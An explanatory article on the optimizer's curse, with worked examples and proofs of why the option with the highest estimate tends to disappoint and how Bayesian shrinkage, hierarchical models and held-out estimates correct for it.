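# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian shrinkage: when to distrust the highest estimate

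## Estimates, selection and prior beliefs

The optimizer's curse is the tendency for an option chosen because it has the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It occurs even if each estimate, taken alone, is right on average, because picking the highest favours options whose errors happen to be positive. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards what the analyst believed about such options beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. The same reasoning applies to capital budgeting, auctions, early-stage medical research and the optimization of AI systems against imperfect measures.

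An executive may spend years funding whichever project her analysts rank first, only to see one project after another earn less than forecast, even though the analyses were careful and nobody inflated the figures. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) opens with a similar executive, who is sceptical when her analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected profit, even though their work looks fair.

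*Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) cites a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman in which 80% of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies felt that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. About 37% thought the overstatement was intentional, and 36% blamed inexperience. The survey recorded opinions rather than the projects' results, and staff who want a project approved may well inflate its forecast. But the executive should expect disappointment even when the forecasts come from honest, experienced staff.

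The true value of an option is what it is actually worth, which nobody knows at the time of choosing. Smith and Winkler describe it as the expected value an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. An estimate is a noisy number that analysts assign to the option before the choice. A $50,000 consulting study yields an estimate, while the exact calculation might cost millions. An estimate is unbiased if its average, over repeated estimation of the same option, equals the true value. If a hundred independent teams made unbiased estimates of the value of a factory worth $10 million, their estimates would average close to $10 million, though any single one could be far off.

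An option's true value is what it would pay on average. A project worth 10 may pay 4 or 16, depending on prices and weather. Over many decisions that luck cancels out, and the remaining gap between payoffs and estimates is the postdecision surprise, the true value of the chosen option minus its estimate, which is called a disappointment when it is negative.

### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each with a true value of 0. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of such estimates fall between −1 and 1. She picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option's true value is 0, so her expected disappointment is 0.85. For any three equally good options with independent normal errors of the same size, the expected disappointment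 is 85% of the errors' standard deviation.

If the analyst had picked one of the three at random, its estimate would have averaged 0 and her expected surprise would have been zero, so the bias comes from picking the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler also give a smaller example, in which two options have equal true values and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one estimate is too high, and the analyst picks an option whose estimate is too high. She therefore overestimates by one unit three times in four and underestimates by one unit once in four, which is an average overestimate of half a unit.

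That count assumes the errors are independent. If both estimates rest on the same guess, such as how much oil is in a field that a company could develop in two ways, their errors may move together. If the errors are identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the excess disappears.

Adding options increases the disappointment, though each extra option adds less. When the options are equally good, the disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten (Smith and Winkler, reprinted in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). With thirty options it is about 2, according to Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

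For a given number of options, expected disappointment is greatest when their true values are equal. If one option is much better than the rest, it usually has the highest estimate, and because its own estimate is unbiased, choosing it brings little disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values were −Δ, 0 and Δ. Most of the disappointment figures they published for this case in 2006 were wrong because of a simulation error, and *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. The corrected figures are higher and fall more slowly as Δ grows. At Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published.

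| Gap between neighbouring true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the gap is 1, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times in four, but she should still expect the option she picks to fall short of its estimate by more than half a standard deviation.

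### Regression to the mean and the prior

The same effect appears in school exams, where nobody is choosing between options. One pupil comes top with 90 in a class that averages 60. On a second exam of equal difficulty, she will most likely score between 60 and 90, even if nothing about her has changed. Her 90 reflected both ability and a good day, and the good day does not carry over to the second exam. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Rasmusen explains managerial caution the same way. If a staffer measured an outstanding-looking project a second time, with a new error, the second figure would probably be lower.

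How far the true value is likely to fall below a high estimate depends on what pupils, or projects, are generally like. The prior is the probability distribution that someone assigns to the true values before seeing the estimates. For example, a prior for pupils' abilities might have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule updates this prior using a pupil's exam mark, and the posterior mean is the pupil's expected ability given that mark.

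When abilities and exam errors both follow normal distributions, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate. The weight on the estimate is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the exam's error has a standard deviation of 5, the weight is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, and the mark of 90 becomes 84. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the weight drops to one half and the 90 becomes 75. This movement towards the prior mean is called shrinkage, and it is larger for noisier estimates. Shrinkage also raises marks below the prior mean, so a 40 on the more precise exam becomes 44.

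Suppose a pupil scores 90 on an exam. Her score is an unbiased estimate of her ability if her average score over many sittings would equal her ability. The posterior mean is instead the average ability of all pupils who score 90. Smith and Winkler argue that someone choosing between options should rank them by posterior mean, because she knows the estimates but not the true values. This requires a sound prior and a sound model of the errors, and Ben-Haim's notes raise the difficulty of obtaining them.

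### Who named what

Several fields discovered the effect independently. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, with the first discussion of the winner's curse, in a 1971 article on bidding for oil leases. The term first appeared in that article, according to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, whereas the executive's analysts estimate the values of many objects. The selection works the same way, because the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated most. Thaler distinguishes winners who lose money from winners who may still profit but get less than their expert estimated. The second case corresponds directly to the executive's disappointment.

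Brown observed in 1974 that, in capital budgeting, the estimates for adopted projects will look too optimistic because firms reject projects with low estimates. Smith and Winkler note that he did not name the effect. Harrison and March introduced the term "postdecision surprise" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler coined "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Gelman (2026) recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that he, Rogard and Lu were independently working on much the same problem. Their paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", came out in 2007.

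Goodhart's law originated in monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control events (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). People now mostly apply the law to proxies, which are measurable quantities that someone optimizes in place of the true value. A proxy's error is the proxy minus the true value. In an example from the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, a university promotes researchers for the number of papers they publish, and some of them split one paper into three. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, divided the law into four mechanisms, including regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy also selects for high error. In his simplest model the proxy is the true value plus random noise. A very high proxy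 usually reflects both a high true value and high noise, so the true value falls predictably short of it. He lists regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as examples. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some merit, because the researchers at the university change their behaviour in response to the measure, while in the three-option case the errors exist before anyone chooses and nobody reacts to the measure.

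### Too high, or the wrong choice?

The executive needs to find out whether the estimate of the top-ranked project is too high and whether she should choose a different project. Even if the estimate is too high, the top-ranked project may still be the best choice.

Gelman's version of the problem separates the decision from the valuation. A decision maker randomly faces one of several situations, each with two possible actions whose payoffs are uncertain. She estimates both payoffs and takes the action with the higher estimate, which is sensible in every situation. But if she averages those winning estimates to value the whole arrangement, the result is systematically too high. Gelman argues that the curse lies in the valuation, and that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions.

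Garrabrant gives similar advice for cases where regressional Goodhart is the only Goodhart effect present. The option with the largest proxy value is still the best bet, even though the proxy overestimates its true value. Someone who also wants to forecast that value accurately can choose with one proxy and then consult another whose error is independent, much as machine-learning researchers test models on held-out data.

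Shrinkage can lower estimates without changing their order. Suppose three projects have estimates of 2, 1 and 0.5, the prior mean is 0 for all of them, and the errors are equally noisy, so that each estimate gets a weight of one half. The posterior means are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The executive keeps her project but plans on half the return, which matters a good deal if she was about to borrow against the forecast. The correction can also change whether she funds anything. If the project costs 1.5 in the same units, it looked worthwhile before the correction and does not afterwards.

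Shrinking estimates can change their order when some are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay gave an example with boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with its true number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls, and the number of sides on the dice can vary between boxes. One box is labeled 50 and used one-sided dice, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine used twenty-sided dice and are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

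The certain 50 is a better choice than the box marked 60, even though 60 is the highest number. The nine noisy numbers average about 49 and vary about as much as twenty-sided dice alone would make them vary, so there is almost no sign that the boxes differ in content. The best guess for the box marked 60 is therefore close to 49. The commenter had in fact put 45 coins in each of the nine. If all ten boxes had used the same dice, the box marked 60 would still have been the best pick, but its expected count would have been lower than 60.

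## Proofs that the chosen option disappoints and that a correct Bayesian estimate does not

The example with three worthless options assumed normal errors with equal spread, but the disappointment does not depend on either assumption. Smith and Winkler proved that the true value of the option with the highest unbiased estimate is on average no higher than that estimate, for any number of options and any distribution of errors.

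### Why the chosen option falls short

Write μ for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Let i be the option with the highest estimate, which the analyst chooses, and let j be the option that is truly best, which she cannot identify. Sometimes i and j are the same option. The surprise is μᵢ − Vᵢ, and it always satisfies

μᵢ − Vᵢ ≤ μⱼ − Vᵢ ≤ μⱼ − Vⱼ

The left-hand inequality holds because the best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one. The right-hand inequality holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate, so subtracting Vⱼ instead of Vᵢ cannot give a smaller result. If option A is worth 10 but estimated at 9, and option B is worth 8 but estimated at 11, the analyst chooses B and the three terms are −3, −1 and 1.

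The last term is positive here because the analyst happened to underestimate A. But A is the best option in every round of estimation and its estimate is unbiased, so the last term averages zero over many rounds. The surprise never exceeds this term, so its average is zero or negative. The same reasoning does not work directly for the chosen option, because which option is chosen changes from round to round depending on the errors.

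Rearranging the terms shows where the disappointment comes from:

Vᵢ − μᵢ = (μⱼ − μᵢ) + (Vᵢ − Vⱼ) + (Vⱼ − μⱼ)

Here μⱼ − μᵢ is the value the analyst loses by not choosing the best option, and Vᵢ − Vⱼ is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds the best option's estimate. Neither can be negative. The remaining term is the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero. The expected disappointment is therefore the average lost value plus the average excess.

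It is zero only if both are always zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through Smith and Winkler's argument, gives a simpler condition, that the surprise averages zero only if the analyst is certain to pick the best option. This is correct when one option is strictly the best. When several tie for best, any of them is a correct choice, but she still overestimates the one she picks, as she did with the three worthless options. The disappointment then disappears only if the tied options also always have the same estimate.

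The argument holds even when errors are correlated, and it requires only the best option's estimate to be unbiased. If cautious staff cut every forecast by a tenth, the average of μⱼ − Vⱼ rises above zero when the best project has positive value, and the chosen project may no longer disappoint.

### Options, noise and gaps

Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, derive the bias for two options differently. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two unbiased estimates is unbiased, but the distance between them is not, because a distance cannot be negative. When the options are equally good, the true distance is zero, and any difference between their errors makes the estimated distance positive. With independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, half the estimated distance averages 0.56, matching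 Smith and Winkler's figure for two options.

For more options, Ben-Haim starts from the fact that the highest estimate falls below a given level only if all the estimates do. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent, the chance of this is the chance for one estimate raised to the power of the number of options. An unbiased, normally distributed estimate falls below the true value half the time. The highest of three does so one time in eight, and the highest of ten less than one time in a thousand.

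The expected disappointment grows more slowly as options are added because each new option is less likely to have the highest estimate. An eleventh equally good option has a one in eleven chance of ranking first, and when it does, its estimate usually exceeds the previous highest by only a little. Going from two options to three adds 0.29 standard deviations, while going from nine to ten adds 0.06.

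Doubling the noise doubles the expected disappointment if the options are equally good, but can increase it much more if they differ, because the best option also becomes harder to identify. Suppose three projects are each worth $2 million more than the last. With normal errors that have a standard deviation of $1 million, the gap between successive projects is two standard deviations and the expected disappointment is about $0.2 million. If the standard deviation is $2 million, the gap is one standard deviation and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, or nearly $1.1 million.

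Errors that move together reduce the disappointment, as in the oil-field case, but errors that move in opposite directions should increase it. Suppose two equally good options have estimates that are each one unit too high or too low. If the errors always have opposite signs, the analyst always picks the estimate that is too high and overestimates by a full unit, compared with an average of half a unit when the errors are independent.

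Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted Smith and Winkler to a simulation error in their original gap figures, and they corrected the figures without describing the error. The original figures are within about 0.01 of the average amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best option's estimate, so the simulation probably compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. If so, the original and corrected figures differ by the rest of the disappointment, which is the average value the analyst loses by not choosing the best option.

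| Gap between neighbouring true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The difference is largest when the gap between the options is moderate. When the options are nearly equal, the analyst often misses the best one but loses little, and when they are far apart, she rarely misses it.

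### Brown, and Harrison and March

In a note on capital budgeting that Smith and Winkler cite, Brown argues that selecting projects by a minimum standard is enough to cause disappointment, even if the projects don't compete with each other. Suppose many projects are each worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are right on average. A firm that funds every project with an estimate above 9 funds only those estimated at 12, and all of them earn 2 less than forecast. The firm never learns that the estimates of 8 were too low, because it did not fund those projects. An auditor who looks only at funded projects would conclude that the staff exaggerate.

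Harrison and March measured surprise as the realized value minus the estimate, so their measure also includes luck in how a project turns out. Because that luck cancels out over many decisions, the inequality also holds for their average surprise.

### Decisions fitted to data

The options may also form a continuous range, as when a firm chooses a price or a portfolio, and the firm may use the same data to make the choice and to forecast the result. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) treats this case in terms of costs. The firm calculates the average cost that each possible decision would have produced on a sample of past observations, and it chooses the decision with the lowest average.

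For any decision fixed in advance, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the true expected cost. The lowest sample average, which serves as the forecast for the chosen decision, cannot exceed the sample average of the truly best decision, so on average it is no higher than the lowest true expected cost. The chosen decision's true expected cost is at least that lowest cost, so the forecast is on average too low or, at best, exactly right. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the expected minimum of several random quantities is no greater than the minimum of their expectations.

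Suppose a clinic uses a single number to forecast its daily patients and measures error as the squared difference between the forecast and the actual number. The forecast with the lowest average error on past days is the average of their patient numbers. If the daily numbers are independent with variance 100 and the clinic has ten days of records, the average error will be about 90 on those days but about 110 on future days, because the forecast fits the random variation in the ten recorded days. With a hundred days of records, the figures would be 99 and 101. Machine-learning researchers call this problem overfitting.

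Estimating the chosen option's value from a separate sample removes the bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this for an analyst who has two independent unbiased estimates, A and B, of each option's value. She chooses the option with the highest A and uses its B as her forecast. The errors in B did not influence her choice, so the forecast's error averages zero. The bias returns if data scientists also use their held-out data, which corresponds to B, to choose between models.

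The drawback of a separate sample is that the analyst ignores the B estimates when choosing and the A estimates when forecasting. If one set is more precise, she can use it to make a better choice and accept a rougher forecast, or the reverse. The B figure is also too low, on average, as an estimate of the best option's value, because it describes the option she chose, which on average is worth less.

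The same post describes an application in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The Q-learning algorithm values an action partly by the highest estimated value of any action that could follow it. It uses the same estimates to pick the following action and to value it, so the result is too high on average even if every estimate is unbiased. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, each learned from different data. It picks the action with one set and values it with the other. In his experiments, Double Q-learning converged faster than the original algorithm.

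Iyengar and colleagues calculate the bias and subtract it, so that the firm can use all its data for the decision. Their formula extends the Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for the fact that a statistical model appears to fit better than it does when judged on the data used to build it. They tested the formula on a portfolio problem with 40 dimensions and 100 observations, where they had to choose how strongly to guard against errors in the data. The sample average underestimated the cost. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the decision on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, overestimated the cost because each round had less data to fit. The new formula followed the true cost closely enough to find the best setting.

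Leaving out one observation at a time performed about as well, but it required a new optimization for every observation. The formula requires only one, although the analyst must know the cost function and the decision rule in some mathematical detail.

### Combining the estimate with a prior

Splitting the data or subtracting the bias corrects the forecast for an option already chosen. Smith and Winkler instead recommend correcting every estimate before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the normal case, the correction is the same weighted average that reduced the pupil's exam mark from 90 to 84.

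Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate V equals the true value plus a normal error with variance σ². Bayes' rule gives the probability of a particular true value μ, once the estimate is known, as proportional to the prior probability of μ times the probability of seeing V if μ is right. The product of two normal curves is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. The peak is where

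(μ − m) / τ² = (V − μ) / σ²

Solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

posterior mean = (prior variance × estimate + noise variance × prior mean) / (prior variance + noise variance)

The remaining uncertainty has variance τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²), which is 20 for the pupil. That is less than the exam's error variance of 25 because the prior adds information.

### Why the corrected estimate does not disappoint

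Now suppose the analyst calculates a posterior mean for every option and chooses the highest. The curse does not return, even at a lower level, though she is still picking the largest of several uncertain numbers. This is because her choice depends only on the estimates, and the posterior means already take all of those estimates into account.

The three projects with estimates of 2, 1 and 0.5 have posterior means of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so she chooses the first. Across all the occasions on which she would see exactly these three estimates, the first project is sometimes worth 2 and sometimes worth nothing, but by the definition of a posterior mean its true value averages 1. She chooses it and forecasts 1 every time, so her surprise averages zero.

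The same holds for every other set of estimates. In symbols, let k be the option with the highest posterior mean, and let Mₖ be that posterior mean. Once the estimates are known, k and Mₖ are both fixed, and therefore

average of (μₖ − Mₖ), given the estimates = Mₖ − Mₖ = 0

The overall average surprise is an average of these zeros, so it is zero too.

The analyst's surprise would still average zero if she picked the option with the lowest posterior mean, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet, because the proof does not depend on choosing the highest. Nor does it require normal distributions or independent errors, as long as the averages exist and she calculates the posterior means correctly. The same conditioning shows that choosing the highest posterior mean gives at least as much true value on average as choosing the highest raw estimate, with a gain only where the correction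 changes her choice.

The result for the Bayesian estimate assumes that the decision maker's prior matches the way the true values arise and that her model of the errors is correct. Her posterior mean is an average over her beliefs, while her average disappointment depends on what actually happens. If her beliefs are wrong, she may be disappointed on average even though she expects not to be. A prior that is too wide leaves part of the optimizer's curse in place.

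*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises a puzzle about this assumption. A nearly flat prior treats a vast range of true values as about equally likely. With such a prior, the posterior means are almost identical to the raw estimates. If choosing by raw estimate leads to disappointment, how can choosing by posterior mean avoid it?

The size of the curse under different priors explains this. Suppose three true values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1 + τ²), and the highest exceeds the prior mean by 0.85 times that on average. The correct posterior mean keeps only a share τ² / (1 + τ²) of the excess. The rest is the disappointment of an analyst who uses raw estimates:

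expected disappointment = 0.85 / √(1 + τ²)

If τ is 0, this gives the familiar 0.85. It falls to 0.60 when τ is 1, to 0.27 when τ is 3 and to 0.08 when τ is 10. When the options are as spread out as a flat prior implies, the highest estimate almost always belongs to the best option, and raw estimates cause hardly any disappointment. But an analyst who uses a flat prior for options that are in fact similar will, on average, be disappointed by almost the full 0.85, and her Bayesian calculation will not show it.

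A commenter on Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* was confused for a similar reason. The curse seemed to break the tower property, the rule that an average of conditional averages equals the overall average. The zero-surprise proof relies on this rule. The commenter resolved the conflict by noticing that the analyst only estimates the payoffs from samples, so the chosen option is random. The rule applies to posterior means, which are averages of true values given the samples, but a raw estimate is not such an average, even when it is unbiased.

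### Learning the prior from the options

An analyst often has no prior ready. But if she is comparing many options of the same kind, their estimates contain information about what such options are generally like. A hierarchical model treats the prior's mean and spread as unknowns too. The true values are drawn from a common distribution, the estimates depend on the true values, and the analyst infers both the distribution and the true values from the estimates.

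In the example of the nine boxes of gold coins, the numbers on the boxes average about 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The error in each number is the difference between two twenty-sided dice, which has a variance of 66.5. If the errors are independent of the contents, the variance of the numbers is the variance of the contents plus the variance of the errors, so the contents have an estimated variance of only about 5. The weight on each number is then 5 / 71.5, or about 0.07. The box marked 60 is 11.4 above the average, so its estimate is 48.6 plus 7% of 11.4, or about 49.4 coins.

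Empirical Bayes is the shortcut of estimating the prior's spread and then treating it as known. *Hierarchical Bayes*, an online explanation of the method, describes two extremes. If the estimated spread is zero, the method treats the options as indistinguishable and moves every estimate all the way to the common average. If the spread is very large, the estimates hardly move.

With only nine boxes, however, the variance of 5 is a rough guess, and a few different dice rolls could have produced an estimate of 0 or 40. A full Bayesian analysis therefore assigns a probability distribution to the prior's mean and spread, and averages over the values that are plausible given the data. Gelman, Rogard and Lu took this approach in their parallel paper. In his July 2026 post, Gelman explains that Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while his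 group studied many separate choices between two options. He considers both to be cases of one general principle. He thinks Smith and Winkler's paper is better because it made a much stronger case that the problem matters. His own group's paper had received three citations in about twenty years, which he attributes partly to its dry title.

In Rogard and colleagues' example, each school district can use one of two methods of teaching mathematics, and the better method varies by district. Planners want to choose the better method in each district and forecast the national average score that would result. They have a few pupils' scores under each method in each district. The hierarchical model pulls each method's estimated result in a district towards that method's average across all districts, and pulls it further when pupils' scores vary more.

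The value of the method chosen in a district can differ from the value of the method that is truly better there. Suppose that after seeing the data, the planners expect both methods to produce the same score, with independent normal uncertainty about each and a standard deviation of one point. They cannot expect to gain anything by choosing one over the other. But the truly better method scores 0.56 points higher on average than either particular method, and only further research could help the planners gain that difference. The zero-surprise proof concerns the value of the method they choose now.

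Rogard and colleagues tested the Bayesian method in simulations with 20 districts and three pupils per teaching method in each, using 160 sets of true values and 50 sets of scores for each set. They compared it with the raw estimates and with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, measures how far the highest estimates overshoot and subtracts that amount. The Bayesian method and the bootstrap had similar results, and both had less bias than the raw estimates. But reducing the bias could add variance, and one of the two corrections had a larger mean squared error than the raw estimates. The simulated data came from the kind of normal model that the Bayesian method assumes, so the experiment shows how well the method estimates an unknown mean and spread when the form of the model is right.

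Rogard and colleagues suggest that an analyst with few options might prefer a more informative prior for the mean and spread. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version uses such a prior for the mean. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, it moves each estimate towards a weighted average of a general prior mean and the average of the current estimates.

Suppose an executive believes from experience that projects of a certain kind return 5 on average, and her uncertainty about that average has a variance of 4. Her analysts present four projects whose estimates average 11. If estimates of such projects have a variance of 16 around their common average, the average of four estimates has a variance of 16 / 4 = 4. Experience and the new estimates therefore count equally, and she should move each estimate towards 8. With sixteen projects averaging 11, the variance of their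 average would be only 1, and she should move the estimates towards 9.8.

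## When shrinkage changes which option is best

The posterior mean gives an executive a forecast that is right on average. If her prior is correct and the errors are normal, it changes which project she should fund only when the estimates differ in reliability or the projects are of different kinds.

### Similar options, equally reliable estimates

Suppose the true values of some projects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate has an independent normal error, also with variance 1. Shrinkage then halves every estimate. This keeps the order, as with the projects estimated at 2, 1 and 0.5, so the executive should fund the project with the highest estimate. With two projects, she will pick the truly better one only three times in four, and nothing else she knows would improve those odds.

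Considering more options raises the winner's true value, even though the highest of many estimates tends to contain the most error.

| Number of options | Average winning estimate | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

An executive who trusts the raw estimates overestimates the value of the project she funds by 2.29 on average with 1,000 options, almost four times as much as with three. The project is also worth almost four times as much on average. If she considered only three options to reduce her disappointment, she would give up 1.69 of true value on average, when she could instead correct the error by halving the forecast.

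Each extra option adds less than the one before. Going from three options to ten adds an average of 0.07 per extra option, while going from ten to 1,000 adds about 0.001 per extra option. If studies are expensive, she also has to choose between many rough studies and a few precise ones. Suppose she can pay for 40 measurements, each with an error variance of 1. The winner is worth 1.53 on average if she measures 40 projects once each, 1.52 if she measures 20 projects twice each, 1.38 if she measures ten projects four times each, and 0.98 if she measures four projects ten times each.

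Giving to the top two or three charities instead of one, as a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests, reduces the bias but also does less good. With ten options, dividing the money equally among the top three lowers the average disappointment from 1.09 to 0.75, and it lowers the average true value by the same amount.

### An estimate chosen at random and an estimate chosen for being highest

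If an analyst's prior is correct, she should shrink an estimate of 3 by the same amount whether or not it was the highest of a thousand. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994, and it surprised many of his colleagues, because classical methods generally do adjust for selection.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated the point with simulated drugs. He drew true effects from a normal distribution with variance 1 and gave each estimate an error variance of 4, so the posterior mean is a fifth of the estimate. Each run had ten drugs. He picked one at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest estimate in another 500. The slope of true effect against estimate was 0.19 for the randomly picked drugs and 0.20 for those with the highest estimates, and theory gives 0.20 for both.

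Shrinkage reduced all the estimates by the same proportion, so the highest ones fell the most. Senn explains that the prior describes the whole population of drugs, so the other nine estimates are a random sample from a population the analyst already knows. He notes that the simulation reflects only its own assumptions, so it illustrates the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real drugs.

*Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves the same result for any rule that selects true values and their estimates together, as when a company tests many different changes to a website and looks at the ones that did well. The result does not hold if the company tests a single change many times and keeps only the successful tests. If the change is worth nothing and the tests have a standard error of 1, the results above 1.5 will average about 1.9. An analyst who sees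 only those tests must allow for the missing ones, because a test's chance of passing the threshold depends on the true value she is trying to estimate.

### Unequal reliability

Shrinkage can change which option ranks highest when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. A speculative project has an estimate of 3 with a noise variance of 4, and a well-studied project has an estimate of 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.5. The weight on the speculative estimate is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so its posterior mean is 0.6. The weight on the other estimate is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, so its posterior mean is 1.0. The well-studied project is therefore the better choice, even though its estimate is half as high.

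The speculative project would need an estimate above 5 to overtake the other project. Even at 3, it has about a 35% chance of being the better project, so investigating it further could be worthwhile. If the executive could learn its exact value before choosing, she would expect to gain about 0.19, because she would switch whenever that value was more than 1. A second independent study that also estimated 3 would cut the noise variance to 2 and raise the posterior mean to 1.0, tying the two projects. A third would raise it to about 1.3. She would learn much less from the second study if it relied on the same data as the first.

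When an estimate is below the prior mean, more noise raises the adjusted estimate. With the same prior, an estimate of −1 with a noise variance of 4 becomes −0.2, while an estimate of −0.5 with a noise variance of 0.5 becomes −0.33. If the executive has to accept one of these projects, she should take the one with the lower original estimate.

*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates unequal reliability with two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. At the time, BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each with the average beer's score of 3.66. With the same formula and average,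 the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

Adding imaginary reviews is a form of shrinkage. In the normal model, the right number to add is the error variance of a single review divided by the variance of true quality. The exact number hardly matters here, because the older restaurant stays ahead as long as the site adds more than about 0.7 imaginary reviews. It can matter a great deal when the options are closer. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a higher number, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when the site lowered it.

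He also imagines someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses wildly that $1,000 spent on medical research would save two lives. If such donations save no lives on average, and the error in her guess has the same variance as their true effects, her estimate shrinks from two lives to one and the options tie. If her guess is noisier, she should save the child.

The same reasoning applies to estimates of risk. The blog post *error adjusted expected value* (2011) argues that the estimated chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth within a century should get nearly full weight because it rests on robust evidence. It says a rough guess at the chance that some futuristic technology will destroy the world should barely move anyone from their prior.

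### Different kinds of options

The analyst may also need different priors for different options. Suppose an executive is considering a type of project whose true values average −1, with a variance of 1, so about 84% of such projects lose money. Her analysts estimate the value of one project at 2, with a noise variance of 4. The posterior mean moves a fifth of the way from −1 to 2, which gives −0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0, so she should decline the project, although its unbiased estimate is well above zero. She should accept it only if the estimate were above 4, or if the estimate of 2 came from a more precise study. With a noise variance of 0.5, for example, the posterior mean would be 1.0.

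Different prior means can also reverse the order of two projects with equally noisy estimates. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, each estimate shrinks halfway toward its group's average. An estimate of 2.5 for a project from a group that averages −1 then becomes 0.75, while an estimate of 2 for a project from a group that averages 0 becomes 1.

Groups can differ in spread as well. Suppose two groups both average 0 and all estimates have a noise variance of 1, but the true values have a variance of 0.25 in one group and 4 in the other. An estimate of 3 in the narrow group shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 in the wide group shrinks only to 1.6. A high estimate is more believable in the wide group because high true values are more common there.

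An analyst who does not know a group's average can use a hierarchical model. In Senn's version, chemically similar drugs form a class with its own average effect. One drug has an estimate of 3, and the others in its class average 1. With a noise variance of 0.5, a model without classes would give that drug a posterior mean of 2. If all drugs in a class are equally effective, its posterior mean drops to 1.27 with five drugs in the class and to 1.01 with a hundred. If half the variation in true effects lies between classes and half within them, the posterior mean happens to be 2 for any number of drugs. If more than half lies within classes, it is slightly above 2.

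Shrinkage does not change the order of drugs within a class, because it pulls them all towards the same average by the same proportion (if the drugs are truly equal, they all tie). It can change the order of drugs from different classes. Suppose half the variation lies between classes and each class has five drugs. A drug estimated at 3 has a posterior mean of 2.0 if the other drugs in its class average 1. A drug from another class estimated at 2.6 is the better choice if the other drugs in its class average 2.4, because their high estimates raise its posterior mean to 2.17.

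### Errors that grow with the estimate

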